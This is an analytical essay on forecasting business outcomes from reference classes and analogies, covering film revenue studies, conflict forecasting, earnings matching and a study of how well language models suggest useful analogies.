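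It is also unclear how much of an improvement an error of 25% would be. A studio head put his studio's average error at 100%, so Lovallo told him he could cut it by 75%. The executive declined his help. But the executive's examples were films he expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, which are errors of 50% of the forecast. Reducing the error from 50% to 25% would halve it, which is what the 2013 article claimed for the similarity-weighted averages. McKinsey Quarterly gives a third figure, a 70% reduction from using the correct reference class, without specifying the starting point.

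The similarity-weighted average may have two advantages over regression, and the comparison does not separate them. The average requires no assumption about how revenue changes with budget or genre, while a standard regression usually assumes a simple relationship. The average also uses the moviegoers' ratings, which the regression lacked. Giving both methods the same ratings would separate the two effects. If the regression then did equally well, the advantage would have come from the ratings rather than the formula.

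Nineteen films are too few to establish which method is more accurate. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would come closer on at least 13 of the 19 about one time in six. Average errors are even less reliable than a count of wins, because a single film can have a large effect on them. If both methods were off by $20 million on each of 18 films, but on the last film, a surprise hit, one was off by $400 million and the other by $20 million, their average errors would be $40 million and $20 million. The second method would look twice as accurate because of one film.

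Surprise hits on that scale are common in the business. De Vany and Walls, in *Uncertainty in the movie industry*, found that a few blockbusters dominate average revenue and that the revenue distribution has infinite variance, so even an average over many films can jump when the next blockbuster arrives. Follows (2026), in *How to make money in film when nobody can predict a hit*, gives the example of *Obsession*, which cost about $750,000 to make and had already grossed $297 million worldwide. If nineteen cheap films earned $5 million each and a twentieth earned $297 million, their average would be $19.6 million, almost four times what each of the other nineteen earned. That average matters to a studio financing many such films, but it is a poor guide to what any one film will probably make.

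The skew makes the choice of comparison films important too. In the three-film example, the $160 million hit had a similarity of only 0.2, yet removing it would lower the forecast from $58 million to $42 million. Lovallo said the researchers formed the class from films that matched on genre, actors and story line. This rule leaves less room for manipulation than picking films one at a time, but someone still has to decide which story lines match. Lovallo advised teams to agree on the comparison cases before anyone sees the forecast.

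### Other tests of forecasting from analogies

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, had already tested whether experts predict better when they use analogies systematically. They sent experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. Experts were given three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. Some simply made a prediction. Others listed similar conflicts, rated how similar each one was from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy as the forecast.

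Green and Armstrong found that these forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts and 28% for chance. Forecasts from analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. However, the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted as unaided 44 forecasts from experts who could not think of an analogy. The analogy group contained only people who knew of at least one similar conflict, so some of its advantage may have come from that knowledge.

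The results are mixed on how many analogies to use. Experts who thought of only one analogy made forecasts that were 38% accurate, compared with 56% for those who thought of two or more, but the forecasts still relied on the closest analogy. Experts who could think of several may have known more about the subject or had a better chance of finding a close match. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies in four different ways, three of which used the similarity ratings, accuracy fell to 39% or 40%.

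This counts against similarity weighting, at least for conflicts. Two advantages of the film study could explain why pooling worked better there. Film revenues can be averaged, while the outcome of a strike is one of a few categories. Lovallo's moviegoers also rated films from a class the researchers had chosen, whereas Green and Armstrong's experts each supplied their own analogies and may have used the rating scale differently.

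In 22 cases, experts made predictions that their own analogies did not support, and only 25% of these predictions were right. Applying Green and Armstrong's rule to the same analogies would have raised that to 45%. Like Seymour Fox with his curriculum teams, these experts had useful information about similar cases but did not use it.

Analogies were also less accurate than another method at predicting conflicts. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, structured analogies were right 45% of the time and simulated interaction, a form of role-playing, 62%. Role-playing makes forecasters consider how each side will respond to the other, which people fail to do when they neglect competitors.

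Evidence from business forecasting is also mixed. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 study in which a structured method of reasoning from past cases predicted the sales of two products during promotions no more accurately than an expert buyer. Easton, Kapons and colleagues had more success with company earnings in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*. They matched a firm's recent earnings history to those of comparable firms and based the forecast on what those firms earned next. On data the model had not used before, this method was more accurate than popular regression models or assuming that earnings would stay the same. The result supports the general idea of forecasting from similar cases, though the method measures similarity from the firms' accounts rather than asking people to judge it.

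A much larger film study illustrates how difficult box-office prediction is. In *Copycat vs. Original*, Chao, Kim and Li (2025) collected data on 35,794 films and trained a neural network on about 70% of them. The network used each film's budget, cast, distributor, release date and content keywords, and learned to connect the keywords with images on film posters. Of the 7,196 films in the test set, only 337 earned more than $100 million, while just over half earned less than $1 million.

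The average percentage error was 57% for films that earned between $100 million and $1 billion, 93% for those that earned between $1 million and $100 million, and about 4,700% for those that earned less than $1 million. Percentage errors can be very large for small films because a forecast can be too low by at most 100% of the actual revenue, but too high by any amount. Lovallo's 25% is much lower than these figures. The moviegoers may have noticed things that the network missed, but the comparison is rough because the two studies covered very different ranges of films.

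Chao and colleagues also measured how closely each film's keywords matched those of earlier hits. Adding this measure reduced the network's prediction error by only about 2%. This doesn't directly test similarity-based forecasting, which also requires comparing a film with past flops. Films that resembled a recent hit tended to earn more than other films, but among them, those that resembled the hit more closely earned slightly less, and those that came out after other imitators also earned less. This pattern raises a problem for similarity-based forecasting because audiences may tire of a formula, in which case a new film's similarity to a past success is partly a reason to expect it to do worse.

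The network's error also more than doubled, from 0.30 to 0.73 on the researchers' scale, when they tested it on 789 films released between April 2023 and December 2024. The original test films came from the same years as the training films, but a studio deciding what to make next has to predict how films will do when they come out later than any in its reference class.

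## How firms have chosen and used comparison cases since 2012

The film raters had plenty of earlier films to compare with a new one, but a company entering an unfamiliar business may have few obvious comparisons. It first has to decide whether past cases are the right tool. Courtney and colleagues offered a guide to that choice in 2013, in which managers consider whether they know what produces success in this kind of venture and whether they can predict the range of possible results. Managers who know the causes should be able to write confident if-then statements about the project and put numbers on them.

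The guide illustrates this with five decisions that executives at McDonald's might face.

| Decision | Causes of success known? | Results predictable? | Recommended tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to open a US restaurant | Yes | Yes, closely | Discounted cash flow |
| Whether to launch a new sandwich | Yes | A range, with probabilities | Simulations, decision trees or a pilot |
| Entering an emerging market for the first time | Yes | No | Written scenarios, plus past cases |
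| Selling consulting services to other food businesses | No | A range | Past cases |
| Responding to the backlash over obesity | No | No | Past cases |

The standard tool for the first decision is discounted cash flow, which adds up what a project's expected future cash is worth today. It works for restaurant sites because McDonald's knows how traffic, local population and nearby competitors affect sales. McDonald's would not know what makes a consulting business succeed, but it could find out how similar ventures had done, since companies guard their results less closely than the details of their business models. For the obesity problem, the guide suggests studying how the tobacco, firearms, gambling and soft drink industries dealt with hostile publicity and legislation.

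The guide therefore relies most on past cases in situations where managers know least, and those situations often have the fewest good cases. McDonald's has opened thousands of US restaurants, and a sales model fitted to their results is already close to an outside view. The obesity backlash, however, has only a few loose parallels. Averaging what happened to tobacco and gun companies would be little help in forecasting hamburger sales, although their experience might well give McDonald's ideas about what to do.

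Courtney and colleagues also recommend past cases as a check on projects that look certain. If the forecast return is higher than any similar project has earned, the forecaster is probably overconfident. This check is necessary because the guide relies on managers' own diagnosis, and an overconfident manager will say that she knows the causes and can predict the results. To counter this, Courtney and colleagues propose choosing the tool openly, so that colleagues can ask why the manager has ruled out other plausible outcomes. A simpler safeguard would be to compare every large project with past cases, whatever its managers say about it.

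### Why firms resist

Lovallo recalled on the McKinsey podcast that he asked the head of a film studio how many analogies the studio used to forecast a film's revenue. The executive said sometimes one, and at most two. Lovallo offered to forecast the studio's next group of films and charge nothing unless the forecasts helped. The executive declined, saying, "I don't want evidence out there that I should've done something different." He said that he chose 12 films a year and would have the job for only a few years, and that doubts about the method were not the problem.

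This was a sensible answer for him. He would choose 36 films in three years. If only three or four in ten avoid a loss, 22 to 25 of them would lose money even if he chose as well as anyone else. Each of those could pass for bad luck unless there was a forecast on file, which would let his employers pick out every flop he had approved despite a poor forecast. He preferred to have no forecast, which differs from strategic misrepresentation, where people distort a forecast to win approval. The studio's owners would have gained from the evidence he wanted to avoid, so they might have been better customers for Lovallo.

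Other companies lack the staff to do the work. Tim Koller, a McKinsey partner, said on the podcast that corporate finance teams often have barely enough time to add up the figures their business units send, which leaves headquarters with only the information the units choose to report. Private-equity firms, by contrast, employ analysts who constantly examine the companies in the firms' portfolios.

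Courtney and colleagues describe a technology company where the heads of business units pressed the forecasting group to raise their units' revenue estimates. The company did not charge the units for the capital they spent on research and development, so an inflated forecast cost them nothing. They suggest having the forecasters report to the chief financial officer. This would remove some of the pressure, but if Koller is right about finance departments, the company would also have to give the forecasters time to look for cases.

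Executives often object that building a reference class takes too long. McKinsey Quarterly cites Kalev Sepp as a counterexample. Sepp, a former US special forces officer, compiled a list of 53 counterinsurgency conflicts in 2004 to help the American military in Iraq. He worked alone and took little more than 36 hours, though Lovallo says 72 hours at one point in the podcast and 48 at another. Even three days is short compared with the time a company spends planning a large investment. But historians had already written about the conflicts on Sepp's list, and companies seldom publish accounts of their failed projects. Koller thought finding cases would be fairly easy in the chemical industry, where plants are large and visible and people know how their competitors' projects went.

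### Agreeing on the cases first

A team that chooses its own comparison cases can easily steer the forecast toward the answer it wants. Suppose it finds eight plausible cases, of which three succeeded. Depending on which five it keeps, the success rate can range from 0% to 60%. Lovallo therefore wanted teams to agree on the cases in advance. The agreement has to include the most senior decision maker, who could otherwise send the analysts back to find a different class of cases if they disliked the answer.

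Agreeing on comparison cases works best when the people choosing them want different answers. Lovallo gave the example of settling his late parents' estate with his sister. He was in effect the seller and she the buyer, and they planned to agree on a set of comparable cases that would determine how much she paid him. Each would object to a set biased in the other's favor. Everyone on a project team may want the project approved, so someone with no stake in it should have a say in choosing the cases.

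Another weakness is that people already know how the famous cases ended, so a team can, in good faith, choose a success like the iPhone as a comparison even before calculating anything. It is safer to agree on a rule first, such as including every company that entered a given market between two dates, and then use all the cases that fit.

In the 1970s the music company EMI entered the medical market with the CT scanner, an invention that later won its researcher Godfrey Hounsfield a share of a Nobel Prize. EMI had little experience of selling medical equipment. Competitors with established sales networks overtook it, and it lost money and eventually left the market. McKinsey Quarterly argues that a reference class would have let EMI predict its prospects and plan its entry better. On the McKinsey podcast, Lovallo suggested a class of companies that were new to medical devices and entered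 with a new technology, and said their chance of success was quite low.

This is weak evidence for the method. Neither account lists the companies in the class or gives their success rate, and Lovallo defined the class decades after EMI had failed. Someone who favored the project in 1970 could have proposed a different class, such as companies with a patented invention and no direct competitor, and its success rate might have been much higher. Even with a low success rate, the project might have been worth pursuing, because a company can reasonably take a one-in-five chance of earning ten times its investment. A fair test would be to fix a rule for choosing cases, apply it to many companies entering new markets, including those that succeeded, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The example does show how to find a class for an invention with no precedent. No one had sold a CT scanner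 before, but other companies had taken new devices into unfamiliar markets.

### Fewer analogies, matched on causes

Some strategy researchers prefer one good analogy to many rough ones. They look for a past case in which the same causes were at work, and borrow its strategy. Charles Lazarus modeled Toys "R" Us on the supermarket, with a huge selection, low prices and high volume. Thomas Stemberg founded Staples after asking whether he could create a Toys "R" Us for office supplies. Enron reasoned the same way when it moved from trading gas and electricity to trading broadband capacity, with disastrous results. Bandwidth did not suit the standard contracts that had made energy easy to trade.

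Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin (2005), in *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds*, built a computer simulation to find out when such analogies help. In the main version, a firm enters a new industry and makes nine yes-or-no choices, three in each of three policy areas, which gives 512 possible strategies. Because the value of one choice can depend on the others, a firm that changes one choice at a time may get stuck with a mediocre strategy that no single change would improve.

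Each industry has four visible traits, each with two possible values, so there are 15 other industries to learn from. Only three of the traits affect which strategies work. A firm using analogy decides which traits matter and finds the industry it knows that best matches the new one on those traits. It copies the broad policies that worked there and then improves the details by trial and error. Gavetti and colleagues compared these firms with others that started from random policies, across 1,000 sets of industries. The table shows how far ahead the firms using analogy finished, in percentage points of the best possible performance.

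| Traits the firm matched on | Knew 10% of the other industries | Knew all of them |
|---|---|---|
| All three relevant traits | 6.9 | 14.6 |
| One relevant trait | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| The irrelevant trait first, then two relevant ones | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Only the irrelevant trait | 5.4 | 5.9 |

Firms that matched on the right traits more than doubled their advantage when they knew more industries, but firms that matched on the wrong trait gained little. Because each firm still copied only one industry, knowing more of them helped by making a close match more likely. In a reference class, by contrast, extra cases help by making the average less dependent on luck.

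Even an irrelevant match beat a random start, but the comparison favored analogy because no firm in these runs could abandon its initial policies, even if it had received them at random. When Gavetti and colleagues allowed firms to revise their policies, those that started at random and adapted typically did better than those that stuck to a poor analogy. Analogy helped most when the policy areas depended heavily on one another but the details within each area did not. If all the choices were independent, trial and error worked nearly as well. If the details interacted strongly, firms that copied broad policies could still get too many details wrong.

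The simulation cannot show whether managers would recognize the relevant traits, because the researchers decided which traits each firm would use. Gavetti and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich that gives reason to doubt they would. Stanford students advised on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democracy. Some read that the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, and others in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the US secretary of state during the Vietnam War. These and a few other irrelevant hints made the first group more inclined to recommend force. Yet the two groups gave the same answers when asked how similar the crisis was to the Second World War and to Vietnam, which supports asking for similarity ratings, as the film study did.

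*Strategy Theory Using Analogy* (Carroll and Sørensen, 2024) describes a procedure for comparing companies by the causes of their results. A company finds another that has already achieved the result it wants and writes down why that company succeeded. It looks for a counterpart to each cause in its own situation, then checks whether any differences between the two companies would make the same result less likely. A cause without a counterpart is a problem the company has to solve. Carroll and Sørensen also suggest repeating the exercise with a company that failed, since a close match to it is a warning.

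They try this on Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers. Its founders pitched it to investors as Tripadvisor for jobs. Tripadvisor attracted travelers because many people wrote reviews for free, and the variety of reviewers made the ratings credible. Glassdoor could also draw many varied reviewers, since most people have had an employer. But employees may be reluctant to criticize an employer in public. Job openings are also rarer and less standardized than hotel rooms, so Tripadvisor's way of selling advertising might not work as well.

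Intel is a worse comparison for Facebook, although both were large, dominant companies that invested heavily in technology. Intel benefited from the enormous fixed cost of developing and making chips, and from proprietary standards that tied customers to it. Facebook began in a dorm room and kept its users because their friends were there.

### Finding a strategy and forecasting its result

The 2024 procedure is flawed as a way of forecasting because it begins with a company that succeeded, so a class assembled this way would have a success rate of 100%. To estimate Glassdoor's chances, an investor would also need to include the review sites that failed, and perhaps the many other start-ups that had called themselves the Tripadvisor or the Uber of something. Checking one failed company is useful, but it is not enough to estimate a success rate.

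The approaches also conflict when nobody knows what causes success. Courtney and colleagues recommend averaging similar cases in that situation. Carroll and Sørensen want the company to propose the causes first and reject comparisons that do not share them. This is hard, because experts often disagree about why even a well-known company succeeded. But someone with no idea of the causes will struggle to say which similarities matter. Averaging at least gives a company some protection against mistakes about individual cases, which it would not have if it relied on a single analogy.

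Much of the disagreement goes away if companies use the two approaches for different purposes. A company can take its strategy from a close analogy and then forecast the result from a class of cases that includes failures. Glassdoor's founders, for example, needed a plan, which they could not get from the average return of fifty start-ups. To estimate the odds, their investors needed more than a single success story.

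Teams can also use the class to test the causal story. If several failed review sites also collected free reviews from many people, free reviews alone cannot explain Tripadvisor's success. Lovallo advised teams to record both what each company in the class did and how it turned out, as Sepp did for wars, because the cases may suggest strategies nobody had considered.

### Matching on past earnings

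The earnings study by Easton and colleagues suggests that it can be a mistake to build a reference class from companies in the same industry, which is probably where a manager would start. They made 62,710 forecasts of annual earnings for US companies between 1998 and 2018. For each forecast, they searched about ten years of earlier records for the 90 cases in which a company's earnings over two years, relative to its market value, were most similar to those of the company being forecast. The forecast was the median of what those 90 companies earned the following year, scaled to the company's value. The researchers chose two years and 90 cases using data from before 1996, so they could not adjust the class to suit the results, as someone could with EMI.

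For a typical company, only 16% of the matches came from its own industry, even though the study divided the economy into just 12 industries. The forecasts missed by an average of 6.8% of the company's market value, about a third less than the average error of more than 10% from using the median of all companies. The remaining error was still large, since for a company worth $1 billion it comes to $68 million, more than a year's earnings if the shares trade at 20 times earnings.

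Matching on more characteristics generally made the forecasts worse. A case that has to resemble the company in many ways is unlikely to match it closely in the way that matters most. When Easton and colleagues matched on profit margin and on sales relative to assets, instead of on earnings, the average error rose by 19%, and adding sales growth or debt raised it further. Using more than two years of earnings did not help either. These results are a reason not to add conditions to a reference class until only near-copies of the project remain. They also suggest a limit to causal matching, because a long list of causes may leave no case that fits well.

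The forecast tended to be less accurate when the 90 matched companies had gone on to earn very different amounts, so a wide spread was some warning not to trust it. A company can report the same kind of spread for its own reference class.

Earnings suit this method unusually well because public companies report them every year in a comparable form. A company planning its first acquisition in a new field may have ten cases and no characteristic as informative as last year's earnings for matching them. It could still ask which one or two characteristics have best predicted past results and match on those first, but it should not conclude that it needs 90 cases or that industry never matters.

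### Finding cases and rejecting bad ones

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, compared how well people and large language models think of comparison cases and then match them. The participants, 199 business students and eight models, made 512 attempts in total. Each read two stories. One was about treating a tumor with several weak beams of radiation that converge on it. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Each then tried to solve a business problem. A problem about supplying a factory could be solved with the lesson of the radiation story, and one about a personnel program with the lesson of the dolphin story. Some attempts included a hint that one of the stories might help.

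The researchers measured recall (the share of useful analogies that participants used) and precision (the share of the analogies they used that were right). The 107 students who received no hint reported using the right story 16 times and the wrong one four times. Most used neither story. With a hint, precision was 70% to 75% and recall was 20% to 40%.

Nearly all the models had perfect recall once they received the hint, but a model could also get perfect recall, with a precision of 50%, by citing both stories every time. The models designed to reason step by step were more precise than that, and some were about as precise as the students. They also solved more of the problems, generally finding the right solution at least 60% of the time with a hint, compared with 9% of students on the factory problem and 37% on the personnel problem.

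These models' wrong answers could still sound convincing. Some recommended a separate training program for each department, by analogy with dividing the radiation beam. The argument was coherent but did not account for survivorship bias in the evidence for the program.

Sen and colleagues conclude that models should propose analogies and people should choose among them. The case for leaving the choice to people has since weakened. The best models in the study came close to the students' precision, and the models tested, which included GPT-4 and o3-mini, are far behind those of late 2026. But the students were novices, and experienced executives might have done better.

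The argument for using models to search is stronger, particularly when a team is building a reference class. A company that follows one false analogy may adopt entirely the wrong strategy, but one unsuitable case among fifty usually has little effect on an average. Missing cases can distort the average more if most of them are failures. A team could ask a model for a long list of candidates, including failures, and then apply the rule it agreed on beforehand. It would still have to check the list against other records, because failed projects get less publicity than successful ones and are easier for both people and models to miss.
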